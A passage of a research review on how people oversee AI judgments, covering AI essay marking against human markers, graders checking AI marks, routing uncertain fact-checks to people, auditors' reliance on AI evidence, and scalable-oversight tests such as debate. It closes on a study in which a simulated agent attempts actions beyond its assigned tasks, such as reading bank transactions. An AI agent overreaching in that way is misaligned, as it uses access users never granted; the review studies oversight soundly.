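A correlation of 0.4 with the human marks could therefore mean that the machine grades poorly, if the markers in that course agree with each other, or that it grades almost perfectly, if they don't.

As with an essay, some aspects of a scientific paper are easier to check than others. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) sorts ten criteria for judging scientific papers by whether a reliable right answer exists at the time of review. Only one, whether the paper reports everything it should, is in the most reliable group. Reviewers can partly check whether the methods are sound, but have no reliable way to check how important the work will prove to be.

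### Where machines agree with markers

Yeadon and colleagues had language models from five companies mark several kinds of physics work. The table shows how closely each model's ranking of the work matched the human ranking.

| Work | What the models had | Rank correlation with human marks |
|---|---|---|
| 771 university exam answers | No solution | 0.61 to 0.69 |
| 1,151 school and textbook answers | No solution | 0.72 to 0.85 |
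| The same 1,151 answers | Correct solution | 0.82 to 0.89 |
| The same 1,151 answers | False solution | 0.59 to 0.74 |
| 1,400 scientific plots (three models) | Scoring scale and the student's code | 0.84 to 0.91 |
| 55 essay scripts | No marking guidance | −0.01 to 0.15 |

The models did well on work with features that anyone can check, such as a numerical answer or the labels on a graph. But older AI models had written all the exam, school and textbook answers, and students may make different mistakes. On the essays, the models did not reproduce the human ranking, but this result is hard to interpret because the five markers barely agreed on a ranking themselves. Even a perfect machine would have reached a correlation of only about 0.47 with the markers' average, and with 55 scripts the best model's true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.10 to 0.39.

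The researchers made the false solutions by changing correct ones, for example by multiplying the answer by ten. With no solution, the models' combined marks were off by an average of 12.7% of the available marks. A correct solution reduced this error to 8.3%, while a false one raised it to 31.6%. On five longer questions, all five models gave zero to an answer that the human markers had given full marks. A typing error in the solution given to the models could therefore produce the same wrong mark for a whole class.

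Agreement also varies between universities that teach the same subject. Corsi and colleagues had three language models mark 761 psychology assignments from Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan and Nottingham. They used a fifth of the assignments to choose a prompt for each model and tested the models on the rest.

| University | Rank correlation with human marks | Average error (marks out of 100) | Same degree class as the human mark |
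|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 0.58 to 0.67 | 5.0 to 6.3 | 55% to 62% |
| Nottingham | 0.43 to 0.46 | 5.1 to 5.9 | 48% to 57% |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 0.34 to 0.43 | 8.3 to 8.6 | 34% to 37% |

GPT-5.4 was the best model at ranking assignments from Cambridge but the worst at ranking those from the other two universities. Differences in the mix of good and bad work explained only about an eighth of the gap in average error between Cambridge and Manchester Metropolitan. The rest could come from the assignments, the students' writing or the markers. Each assignment had only one official mark, so the researchers could not check whether markers agreed with each other less at one university than at another.

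The prompt also affected accuracy, more for some models than for others. Across 27 versions of the prompt, the typical error of Google's Gemini 3 Flash ranged from 8.6 to 11.9 marks, while that of GPT-5.4 stayed between 8.8 and 9.5. Giving the models the university's full marking criteria increased Gemini's average error by 1.3 marks and helped none of them. An exam board therefore can't rely on an accuracy figure from another university, or even on its own figure after changing the model or the prompt.

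### The right spread of marks in the wrong order

A machine can match the overall pattern of human marks without being able to tell good essays from bad ones. Yeadon and colleagues illustrate this with five essays that deserve 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20 marks. The first machine in the table comes from their example, and the other two show why average error can also mislead.

| Marks the machine gives | Average error | Order of the essays |
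|---|---|---|
| 20, 18, 16, 14, 12 | 4.8 | Exactly reversed |
| 16, 16, 16, 16, 16 | 2.4 | None |
| 7, 9, 11, 13, 15 | 5.0 | Exactly right |

The first machine's marks have the right average and spread, but it gives the best essay the lowest mark. The third machine has the largest average error, but it is the only useful one because adding five marks to every essay would correct all its errors.

Something similar happened with the physics essays. Without guidance, the models gave an average mark of 52, compared with the human markers' 66, and their combined marks were off by an average of 13.4. When five example scripts with their human marks were added to the prompt, the models' average rose to 64 and their error fell to 3.2 marks, less than half the usual gap between two human markers. But the rank correlation was still only 0.03. Judging by how much the human marks varied, giving every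 script 66 would have produced an average error of only about 2.4 marks. The examples seem to have brought the models' marks closer to the human range without helping the models tell better essays from worse ones.

When human markers put two psychology assignments ten marks apart, the models put them only about 2.5 to 3 apart on average. The models' combined marks were 11.6 too high for assignments that markers had put below 50, and 11.9 too low for those they had given a First (70 or more). Any imperfect marker would show some of this pattern. For example, if two people's marks correlate 0.6 and are equally spread out, assignments that one person marks ten apart will be six apart on average in the other's marks. But the models also bunched their marks together, and explicitly telling them to avoid this did not make any of them more accurate.

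Stretching the marks afterwards doesn't solve the problem, because it leaves the essays in the same order and magnifies the individual errors. Adding 3.9 to every mark Claude Opus 4.6 gave cut its average error from 7.4 to 6.7. When Corsi and colleagues also stretched its marks to match the spread of the human marks, the error rose to 7.6.

A second model is a weak check on the first. All three models erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors had been independent. Agreement among the models was highest at Manchester Metropolitan, where they also agreed least with the human markers.

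People can also mark first, so that the model doesn't influence them, and then use the model to find marks that need a second look. *Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course* (Olivos, Kamelski and Ascui-Gac, 2025) compares human marks on 70 exams with those of an older model, GPT-4o. It suggests reassessing exams where the gap between the two marks falls outside the range that contains 95% of the gaps. But this rule will pick out about one exam in 20 no matter how accurate the marks are, because the range widens when the human and the model disagree more.

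### Twelve graders and 82 answers

A person checking an AI system's marks has to decide what to look at. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues ran workshops with 12 people who had marked students' work in psychology or computer science. The participants had a sample solution and 20 minutes to look for errors in an AI system's marking of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds an answer. The researchers told them that university rules required a person to check the AI system's marks.

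Most participants began by marking every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the machine's. They found this was more work than ordinary marking because of the extra comparison, and they could not get through all the answers this way. One participant knew the task was to oversee the AI but fell back into old marking habits because the answers were laid out like an exam.

When they discussed the task afterwards, all four groups preferred to check only some of the answers. They wanted to check unusual answers and those with zero or full marks, where they expected the machine to do worse. One group also wanted to catch students the machine had wrongly failed. Some participants favoured the answers that were easiest or most fun to check.

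Which answers they checked also affected how they felt about the work. A participant who checked answers with full marks felt bad about taking marks away. Another, who looked for students at risk of failing because of an AI error, had a better experience. The groups then sketched software that would sort the answers for them. Two groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each mark, so that users would not feel they had to go through every answer.

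Checking a subset is sensible when there isn't time to check everything, but Faas and colleagues did not measure how many errors either approach caught. The psychology marks suggest that checking only the highest and lowest marks can miss essays that deserved an extreme mark but got a middling one. If a model gives 62 to an essay that deserves 74, the mark looks ordinary and nobody opens the essay. Short test answers may not have this problem, but graders would need to check a random sample of middling marks to find out.

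These graders checked too much for the time they had, the opposite of what research on automation bias would predict. They had almost no experience of AI marking, had nothing else to do during the session and knew that researchers were studying them. They might well check less after a term of seeing mostly correct marks.

Teachers who used an AI grading tool in their own classrooms were also wary of its scores. In Tian, Liu and colleagues' (2025) *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work*, 19 teachers in Washington State took part in a seven-week pilot. Many valued the tool's written comments as a first draft but distrusted its scores. One teacher found that it had scored some students out of 20 on a test worth 10. A teacher can spot an error like that without reading the student's work, but would have to read the work to catch a plausible wrong score. Two of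 the study's authors work for a company, and only 13 of the teachers returned the survey.

### Does a suggested mark pull the marker towards it?

In three of the four workshop groups, participants said they had felt biased when they checked the machine's marks. To test this properly, researchers could show the same essay to two randomly chosen groups of markers, giving one group a suggested mark of 58 and the other 68. If the second group's final marks were four higher on average, the effect would be 40% of the difference between the suggestions. Markers wouldn't need to give their own mark before seeing the machine's, so this design would also suit those who see the essay and the machine's mark together.

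Faas and colleagues had no such comparison. Corsi and colleagues and Yeadon and colleagues compared machine marks with marks that people had given independently, so their results can't show whether seeing the machine's marks would have changed the people's. The false solutions show that a wrong reference influences language models, but they don't show whether a wrong suggestion influences human markers. The closest evidence comes from people who rated AI-written sentences as accurate or inaccurate, some of whom could see an AI's verdict as they did so.

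### Sending the uncertain cases to people

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, examined this kind of rating using 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given to real users. Three specially trained raters had judged each sentence, and the study treated their majority verdict as correct.

The researchers built an AI checker that split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations and gave a verdict. It was right on 87.7% of the sentences. The 475 people they recruited online, who had no special fact-checking training, were individually right 75.1% of the time. Taking the majority verdict of several people for each sentence raised this to 80.6%.

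People could still improve on the checker by judging only the sentences where its confidence was low. The researchers ran the checker 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that gave the same verdict. They kept its verdict when confidence was above 62% and used people's majority verdict for the other 280 sentences. On those 280, the checker was right 60.5% of the time and the people 71.3%. Combining the verdicts this way raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%.

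These figures imply that the checker made about 236 errors, of which about 111 were among the 280 uncertain sentences. A random sample of 280 sentences would have contained about 34. But the other 125 errors were in sentences where the checker was confident, so nobody reviewed them. Even perfect human raters could have raised accuracy only to about 93.5%. The researchers also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, so the gain could be smaller on new sentences.

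This kind of routing may be harder to arrange for essay marking. Corsi and colleagues had their models state a confidence level for each mark and found these statements uninformative. Repeating the marking might not help either. When the models marked 165 assignments five times, with randomness set to its minimum, the marks hardly changed. The models repeated the same errors, so consistency did not indicate accuracy.

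### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues next tested whether the checker could help people with the sentences it was uncertain about. They divided raters into ten groups averaging 72 people. One group worked unaided, and each of the others saw a different selection of the checker's output. The table compares three of the groups on those 280 sentences. The figure of about 45% is inferred from the published averages.

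| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Search results with quotations helped people when the AI checker was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Adding the checker's reasoning and verdicts helped more when it was right but made people much less accurate when it was wrong. The raters over-relied on the AI, as the radiologists had, even though every rater had read warnings that it could be mistaken. Fok and Weld's argument about verification would predict the benefit of evidence alone. The quotations may also have been sound in some cases where the checker drew the wrong conclusion from them.

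Showing an overall verdict alone had no statistically significant harmful effect, though the result was close to the threshold. Adding a confidence score made people significantly less accurate when the checker was wrong. Showing search results without selected quotations made no measurable difference, and neither did showing one argument for each verdict. The arguments were together twice as long as any other format, so some raters may have ignored them.

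The best format depends on how often the AI checker is right. Compared with showing quotations alone, adding the reasoning and verdicts gained about 7 points when the checker was right and lost about 19 when it was wrong. If those effects held for other sentences, the fuller version would be better only where the checker was right more than about 74% of the time. Jain and colleagues found that some other formats worked better on sentences where the checker's confidence was higher, but there is less reason to ask a person as that confidence rises.

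Paying raters for accuracy did not eliminate over-reliance. The researchers offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. Those who saw the reasoning and verdicts were still much less accurate than unaided raters when the checker was wrong. Larger rewards did reduce over-reliance in the maze experiments, but unlike a route through a maze, a fact may remain uncertain however hard a rater tries to check it.

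### When the raters improve

To see how much the evidence could add to routing, the researchers had 264 people rate the 280 uncertain sentences with the help of search results and quotations. The raters' majority verdicts were right 84.5% of the time, which raised accuracy on the whole set to 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the checker alone and 89.3% for routing to unaided raters.

Some of those last two points may come from practice rather than from the evidence. This round was open to people who had taken part before, while the unaided verdicts came from the first round.

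A later round supports this suspicion. The raters came from the same pool but had more practice, and without assistance they were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. On the uncertain sentences, search results and quotations no longer made a measurable difference. Raters who saw everything, including the reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores, were right on 70.0% of these uncertain sentences, compared with 74.1% for those who worked unaided.

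Routing still worked in this round. With unaided raters it reached 90.3% on the whole set, and with evidence 90.5%.

In the medical studies, experienced readers resisted wrong advice better than novices did. The full display still harmed the sentence raters after practice, probably because they now had more accuracy to lose by following it. Working alone, they judged about three in four of their sentences correctly, while the checker judged only three in five correctly. A display that moved them towards the checker's verdicts could help only if they could tell which ones to reject.

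## Auditors: reliance on algorithmic evidence in financial audits

Financial auditors check a company's accounts for investors and lenders. Some of the most important figures are estimates by the company's own managers, and auditors have to judge them even though the true values may not be known for years, if ever. Raters of AI answers, by contrast, can often settle a claim by searching the web.

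### Checking an estimate

A bank must estimate how much of the money it has lent will never be repaid. It sets this amount aside as an *allowance for loan losses*, which reduces its reported profit, so managers who want to report a high profit have a reason to keep the allowance low. The estimate depends partly on the collateral, the property the bank could take and sell if a borrower stopped paying. Insurers estimate future claims, and companies estimate the *fair value* of assets such as patents, which is roughly what those assets would sell for today.

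Holmstrom (2021), in *The Effect of Opaque Audit Methods and Auditor Ownership on Reliance*, describes three ways auditors can test an estimate made by management. They can examine the method and assumptions behind it, look at what happened after the date of the accounts, or make their own estimate to compare. They usually choose the first, and often rely too much on management's evidence when they do. An independent estimate can correct this, but auditors may lack the data or expertise to make one. They often turn to valuation specialists in their own firm, and the large firms are building AI systems to do some of the specialists' work.

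Auditors also have obligations that most people in advice experiments don't. They have a duty of professional scepticism, which means questioning management's claims. They must document their evidence and conclusions, and in the United States a regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, inspects their work. Its inspectors have criticised auditors for disregarding specialists' evidence that contradicts management. Regulators have also warned that auditors may rely too much on new technology.

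Even when the outcome is known, it may be only weak evidence of which estimate was better. Suppose an insurer's managers expect $560 million in claims, the auditor's specialist expects $588 million, and the total turns out to be $600 million. If claims typically vary around a sound estimate with a standard deviation of $60 million, an auditor who initially thought the two estimates equally plausible should be only about 55% sure that the specialist's was better. She would need about 36 years of claims to have an 80% chance of detecting a consistent $28 million gap. If nobody sells a patent, there may never be an outcome to compare with its estimated value.

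### When the firm's AI contradicts the client

*Man Versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) tested whether auditors give the same evidence less weight when it comes from an AI system. In the working-paper version, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, the participants were 170 audit seniors at the four largest accounting firms. They had four years' experience on average, and only 4% had worked with AI on an audit.

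The seniors played the auditor in charge of a bank's audit. Their firm's evidence suggested that the bank's allowance was too low, which overstated its earnings by $28 million. The dispute was about the value of the collateral. Property prices had risen since the last appraisals, so both sides had raised it, but management had raised it more. The firm had consulted three property price indices, but management had consulted only the two that gave the highest values.

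Half of the seniors read that the firm's evidence came from its own valuation specialists, and the other half read that it came from an AI system called Amadeus. The evidence was identical, and both groups read that the firm considered the source reasonably accurate and approved its use. The researchers also varied whether management had updated the collateral values using what the published paper calls subjective or objective inputs. In the subjective version, bank staff used their judgment and a variety of methods. In the objective version, management applied detailed market data to every loan in the same way.

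The seniors then proposed an adjustment to the bank's figure. The table gives the averages, with the share of the $28 million in brackets.

| Management's inputs | Evidence from human specialists | Evidence from the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective (staff judgment) | $22.1 million (79%) | $19.9 million (71%) |
| Objective (market data) | $19.8 million (71%) | $11.2 million (40%) |

When management used market data, auditors made an adjustment $8.6 million smaller if the evidence came from the AI than if the same evidence came from people, a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations. The source made no clear difference when management relied on staff judgment.

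The gap in the bottom row is large, but the evidence that it depends on management's inputs is weaker. The researchers excluded 29 people who misidentified the source of the evidence or management's method. Twelve of them were among the 47 people who had the AI's evidence and market data, compared with 17 of the 152 in the other groups. Uneven exclusions can undo some of the balance that random assignment creates. With everyone included, the gap between human and AI evidence no longer differed significantly between the two rows (p = 0.16, even on a one-sided test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction).

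Market data may have reassured auditors because they could verify the calculations based on it. If an index of office prices in Indianapolis rises by 0.8%, 0.7% and 0.8% in three successive months, an auditor can confirm that a building appraised at $10 million should now be valued at about $10.23 million. She could check hundreds of these calculations and find them all correct without asking why management had left out a third index. This partial checking favours management, because its choice of data is harder to verify than the arithmetic.

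### Doubting the AI means believing the client

When these auditors discounted the algorithm, they fell back on management's figure, whereas people in the forecasting experiments usually fell back on their own judgment. The percentages in the table work like a weight of advice, with management's estimate in place of the person's first answer. An auditor who gives the firm's evidence a weight of 71% leaves about $8 million of the disputed amount in the bank's earnings, and one who gives it 40% leaves about $17 million. Being wary of the new technology therefore makes an auditor more lenient towards the client here, even though it may feel like scepticism.

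The results show that auditors treated identical evidence differently because of its source. The experiment can't show which adjustment was correct, because the case had no true value. Management's choice of indices suggests bias, but the firm's own estimate could have been too cautious.

The auditors did not fully accept human specialists' evidence either. The working paper cites interviews by Griffith that suggest auditors sometimes discount or even alter specialists' evidence that does not fit their view. Replacing human specialists with AI may therefore add to an existing tendency to side with management.

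The seniors' ratings suggest how this happened. They rated management's evidence more highly when it used market data, whether the contrary evidence came from people or the AI. But higher ratings were clearly associated with smaller adjustments only when the contrary evidence came from the AI. The seniors seem to have seen the same strengths in management's case either way, but to have treated the AI's evidence as a weaker reason to reject it than evidence from people.

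### Explaining the estimate

Commerford and Holman (2022), in *Evidence Specificity and Auditors’ Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, tested whether a fuller explanation would help. They asked 98 audit managers with about seven years' experience to assess an insurer's reserve for claims. Management had set aside $560 million because it expected people to drive much less after the pandemic. An estimate from either the audit firm's specialists or its AI system was based on a smaller drop and came to $588 million. Some managers read a brief outline of the method, while others also read about the specific factors behind the driving forecast.

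| Explanation | Adjustment with human specialists | Adjustment with the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | $19.2 million | $12.8 million |
| Detailed | $15.7 million | $16.7 million |

The detailed explanation closed the gap between the AI system and the human specialists, but about half of the change came from auditors relying less on the specialists. The average adjustment across both sources was $16.0 million with the brief explanation and $16.2 million with the detailed one, so the extra detail did not make auditors tougher on management overall. Explaining estimates fully might help a firm that uses an AI system, but it might make auditors more critical of human specialists at a firm that keeps them.

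The changes within each source were uncertain (one-sided p = 0.13 for people and 0.10 for the AI). Even with the detailed explanation, an auditor can question the reasoning behind the forecast but can't verify how much people will drive.

### Algorithms that learn and methods auditors can't see

An algorithm that learns from new data might seem harder to defend than one with fixed rules, because its method can change between audits. Ulla and Commerford (2023), in *Reliance on Algorithmic Estimates*, tested this with 100 auditors. In the test case, an oil and gas company had recorded a loss of $13.2 million on a patent, and the audit firm's system suggested the loss should be $10.5 million larger. The auditors read that the system used either fixed or learning algorithms, and saw forecasts of natural gas prices that either broadly agreed or diverged widely.

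When the forecasts diverged, auditors proposed adjustments of $6.6 million with the learning system and $5.0 million with the fixed one. When the forecasts agreed, the figures were $5.7 million and $6.7 million. This suggests auditors want a system that can adapt when the future is uncertain. But the evidence is modest, because the key interaction was significant only on a one-sided test (p = 0.04). A two-sided test would give about 0.09, and the same is true of the interaction in Commerford and Holman's experiment. Ulla and Commerford did find the same pattern in a second experiment with 145 people who had business degrees, most of whom had only basic accounting knowledge.

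Holmstrom tested whether auditors would rely more on an opaque method if they had chosen one of its inputs. In her experiment, 161 auditors, nearly all seniors, assessed a company's estimate of future warranty costs. An independent estimate, much higher than management's, came either from a spreadsheet that showed the calculation or from a predictive model that showed only the inputs and the result. Some auditors chose which product features the method should use, and others learned that their team had already chosen them.

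Auditors who chose the inputs felt more ownership of the estimate, but did not rely on it measurably more. On an 11-point scale, the average ratings of how likely management's figure was to be materially wrong ranged only from 5.3 to 5.7 across the four groups. Among auditors who were more familiar with warranties, reliance was lowest when the method was opaque and someone else had chosen the inputs, as Holmstrom had predicted. But she divided the auditors by experience after finding no effect in the full sample, so this result needs a new test.

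Showing people an AI tool's past accuracy may increase their reliance on it more than explaining how it works. In Watson (2024), *Through the Looking Glass*, a dissertation on complex estimates, participants relied more on an AI tool after seeing information about its past reliability. Information about how the tool worked had no significant effect, though Watson thinks the experiment may have been too small to detect one.

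### Auditors who feel their skills losing value

Auditors may also discount AI because it threatens their sense of expertise. *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?* (Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues, 2026) summarises experiments in which highly experienced auditors first ranked their professional skills. Most put analytical thinking near the top and data analytics and IT near the bottom. The auditors then wrote about the importance of either their strongest or their weakest skills.

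Next, the auditors assessed a discount rate that management had used to estimate a fair value. A human specialist advised that the rate was too aggressive. The specialist's qualifications and conclusion were always the same, but in some versions the advice relied more heavily on AI. Auditors who had written about their weakest skills gave the AI-reliant advice less weight and considered the specialist less competent. Those who had written about their strongest skills did not discount the advice in this way. In a second experiment, auditors who had written about their strengths gave AI-reliant advice more weight than auditors in a neutral group.

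The writing task didn't change the evidence, so its effect is good reason to think that some aversion is defensive. But an auditor learns nothing about whether the AI is right by thinking about her strengths, so this remedy could make her equally receptive to bad advice. The article gives no effect sizes, so it is hard to say how much of auditors' aversion defensiveness explains.

### Experiments that can't reveal over-reliance

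In the experiments by Commerford, Ulla, Holmstrom, Peecher and their colleagues, the firm's evidence always challenged a client figure that looked too favourable. Relying more on that evidence therefore always looked like better auditing, just as betting on the model looked like the better choice in the forecasting experiments. To test for over-reliance, researchers would need cases in which the AI's evidence wrongly supports management's figure, such as an allowance that is $28 million too low.

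Holmstrom suggests that less experienced auditors may rely blindly on an opaque estimate they did not help produce. The auditors in her study did not have to document their reasons, which a real audit would require, and she thinks this requirement might make them more careful.

### What carries over from lay people

The bank's auditors showed the opposite of the algorithm appreciation that Logg and colleagues found in lay people. But the human advice in those experiments came from other participants, while the auditors could turn to valuation specialists with advanced degrees and long experience. The senior auditors also doubted the AI's expertise more than the specialists'. Lay people might respond the same way if they had to choose between an unfamiliar algorithm and a qualified expert.

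The business-school and airline experiments linked aversion to seeing an algorithm make mistakes. The auditors had seen no mistakes by Amadeus, so their aversion must have had another cause. But errors do seem to matter to auditors. *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* (Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, 2023) cites a later experiment by Commerford and others in which auditors who heard second-hand about a specialist's errors discounted an AI system's evidence more heavily than a human specialist's.

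Control has not clearly benefited auditors as it did lay forecasters. Lay forecasters were much more willing to use a model if they could adjust its forecasts slightly, but choosing an input had no overall effect on Holmstrom's auditors. The two kinds of control differ, since her auditors influenced the method but could not change its result.

Lay people also respond to accuracy figures, which fits Watson's result. But calculating accuracy requires outcomes that eventually become known, as with warranty claims. A system with an excellent record on warranties might still be poor at valuing patents.

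### Accountability or the missing answer?

Auditors might discount AI evidence because they expect to have to defend their conclusion, or because they will never find out who was right. Having to defend their conclusion would explain why a fuller account of the AI's method helped, and why market data helped management, since a figure backed by detailed data is easier to justify in the audit file. Aghazadeh and colleagues cite research by Cao and others in which people discounted algorithms' advice especially when the risk of inspection was high.

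But an auditor who fears inspection also has a reason to follow the AI, because inspectors object when auditors ignore evidence against management. And when gas prices were uncertain, auditors gave the learning algorithm more weight than the fixed one. If ease of documentation mattered most, they should have favoured the fixed algorithm, because it always works the same way.

Aghazadeh and colleagues tested the effect of accountability more directly, though with 410 online workers instead of auditors. Participants imagined owning a house and estimated its value. They then received a lower estimate from an estate agent or an algorithm and gave a final figure. Some were deciding whether to sell the house (an "operating decision"). Others were reporting its value on a loan application (a "reporting decision"), which a lender would review. Half also read that 90% of the adviser's estimates were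 within $5,000 of the sale price.

| Decision and adviser | Weight of advice, no accuracy figure | Weight of advice, 90% accuracy stated |
|---|---|---|
| Selling, algorithm | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Loan application, algorithm | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Loan application, estate agent | 0.58 | 0.79 |

Without an accuracy figure, people relied on the algorithm more when a lender would review their estimate. Aghazadeh and colleagues suggest that these people expected the algorithm to look objective. On the loan application, the accuracy figure made people rely more on the estate agent but not on the algorithm, perhaps because having to answer to someone made them notice the 10% of estimates that missed. People also gave the algorithm more weight to begin with, which left less room for an increase.

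This makes it unlikely that accountability always turns people against algorithms. It may push them towards whichever source they expect the reviewer to accept, and auditors may expect inspectors to be more comfortable with a certified specialist than with an algorithm. But the experiment tested a milder form of accountability than an audit. Nobody faced a real lender, and on a seven-point scale, people reporting on a loan application were only about 0.4 points more concerned about justifying the advice.

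Auditors don't know the true value, which can explain why they have to judge evidence by its source, its detail and the tidiness of the data behind it. This can't by itself explain why they prefer human specialists, because the true value was just as unknown when the evidence came from people. But it can explain why a mistaken preference would last, since nothing that happens later clearly corrects it. Among the students who talked to an AI adviser, the adviser's record affected how much they relied on it only when they received feedback.

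The results on self-image suggest that neither explanation is complete. Peecher and colleagues changed auditors' reliance with a short writing task, without making the auditors more accountable or more likely to learn the true value.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying both whether a reviewer will read the auditor's reasons and whether the auditor soon learns the outcome. Researchers could use warranty estimates from past cases, where the claims are already known. If feedback closed the gap in reliance between human and AI evidence even when auditors expected a review, the lack of feedback would be the more important cause. If the gap appeared only when auditors expected a review, accountability would be the more important cause.

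## Overseers of AI systems: judging answers and approving actions

Auditors can usually follow the evidence, even if they never learn what a patent was worth, but people who oversee AI systems may not be able to. They have to decide whether an answer about surgery or contract law is right when the system outperforms them on the subject, or whether to let it run a command whose effects they can't foresee. Outside an experiment, they have no correct answers to compare against.

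Research on how a weaker judge, usually a person, can check a stronger system is called *scalable oversight*. Experimenters choose questions whose answers they know but the judges don't, then test whether a method of checking helps the judges. As with essay marking, judges using the method should at least do better than they would by simply accepting the system's answers.

### Questioning a model that is usually right

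*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test with 192 people recruited online. Each person answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they gave a first answer alone, questioned an older OpenAI model, and then answered again. They knew that the model was usually right but not always. When the researchers tested it beforehand, it answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly.

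The instructions suggested ways to expose a weak answer, such as asking the model for specific facts first or asking about each option as a separate true-or-false question in a new conversation. People spent about seven minutes on each question.

Participants were right 55% of the time alone and 71% of the time after questioning the model. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted its original answers. On average, the probability they gave to the model's answer rose from 53% to 81%. It rose even when the answer was wrong, but only about half as much as when the answer was right, measured in log-odds.

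Participants' questions didn't help because they rejected too many of the model's right answers relative to the wrong ones they corrected. They ended up with the right answer to 72 of the 192 questions (38%) that the model got wrong. Their overall accuracy implies that they ended up with the wrong answer to about 18% of the questions it got right. They were therefore about twice as likely to reject the model's answer when it was wrong as when it was right. With a model that is 75% accurate, they would have to be more than three times as likely for rejecting its answers to improve accuracy.

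Even the 72 successes slightly overstate the participants' skill. In 20 of them, the model gave the right answer during the conversation, so people only had to agree with it. In 40 others, people got the model to contradict itself or worked out the answer by combining several replies. This took some skill, but looking for contradictions doesn't help when a model is consistent.

Before the conversation, half of the participants also read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer. This is a very short version of *debate*, a proposed method in which two copies of a model argue opposite sides in front of a judge. Debate depends on true claims being easier to defend than false ones. Participants who read both arguments moved less towards the model's answer. They were more accurate when that answer was wrong and not measurably less accurate when it was right.

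That gain applied to only a quarter of the questions, so it made little difference overall. People who read the arguments finished at 73% and the others at 69%, and the planned test showed no clear benefit. The result for wrong answers came from an exploratory analysis and needs to be tested again. Recchia and colleagues cite a similar pattern in an experiment with AI judges, but those judges also did worse when the model was right.

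### Twenty minutes of research for each answer

Seven minutes without outside sources may have been too little. In a second study, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers in Britain $17.50 a question to answer 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers read an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without AI tools. Half of them also received a list, written by GPT-4, of points to look up when checking its answer. A separate group of ten people did the research without seeing any AI output.

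| What people had | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer and online research | 74% | 4 points |
| The same, plus a list of points to look up | 73% | 6 points |
| Online research only | 73% | 12 points |

Copying GPT-4's answers would have earned a score of about 75%. The people who saw those answers clustered around that score, despite doing about 16 hours of research each. The ten who worked alone scored between 50% and 90%, and two of them beat all 106 freelancers. Ten people are too few to show that research alone works as well, but the clustering suggests that people who saw an answer mostly kept it.

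Doing research also made people more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers. If they had correctly weighed what they found, their confidence in a false answer should have fallen on average, because evidence is more likely to count against a false claim than for it. Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, suggesting that people grew more confident in the conclusion whenever they found support for any part of the answer.

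This could happen, for example, on a question about which of two Lojban sentences meant "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." GPT-4 explained the sentence piece by piece and listed points to check, including the translation of "At the funeral, I". Both options began with the same words, so confirming that translation could not show which option was right. Similarly, some auditors verified management's arithmetic without questioning its choice of price indices.

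Another possible explanation is that the websites people found were also misleading where GPT-4 was wrong, because GPT-4 learned from similar text. To separate the two explanations, researchers could measure how searching online affects confidence in the same wrong answers among many people who haven't seen GPT-4's responses.

The last 39 freelancers could earn another $15 for each right answer, but research still raised their confidence in wrong ones. The list of points did not help either, perhaps because experts thought only about 40% of the points were likely to lead a layperson in a useful direction.

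### Why an earlier experiment looked better

Bowman and colleagues reported a more encouraging result in 2022. People who talked to a language model did better than either the model or people alone, both on exam questions and on questions about long passages of text. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that, on the exam questions, people were less likely to be right when they exchanged more than one message with the model. This suggests that many of them succeeded by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest.

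Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest, which gives her a score of 47.5%. A model is right on 70% of the questions she knows and 70% of those she doesn't. If she answers the questions she knows and accepts the model's answers to the rest, she scores 79%, nine points more than the model, without examining any of its arguments. But if a better model is right on 90% of the questions, including all of those she knows, the same strategy scores 90%, no better than the model alone.

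The reanalysis doesn't prove that people used this strategy. They may have had longer conversations about harder questions, which would also make long conversations look unsuccessful. The reanalysis also doesn't explain the gains on the long passages. It does fit the later results, since Recchia and colleagues deliberately chose questions their participants knew little about. The researchers knew of no published test with human judges and a leading model in which an oversight method beat letting the model choose an answer and argue for it.

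### Approving an agent's actions

An AI *agent* carries out tasks such as sorting email, buying tickets or editing files, and many prompt the user for permission before they act. The user has to judge what the action will do and whether it is part of what she asked for.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, which included clearing an inbox and travelling to an airport. Eleven were needed for the assigned tasks. The other seven, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget, went beyond those tasks.

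One group had to approve or deny every action. For a second group, an AI model approved some actions and left the rest for the person to decide. People in the third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

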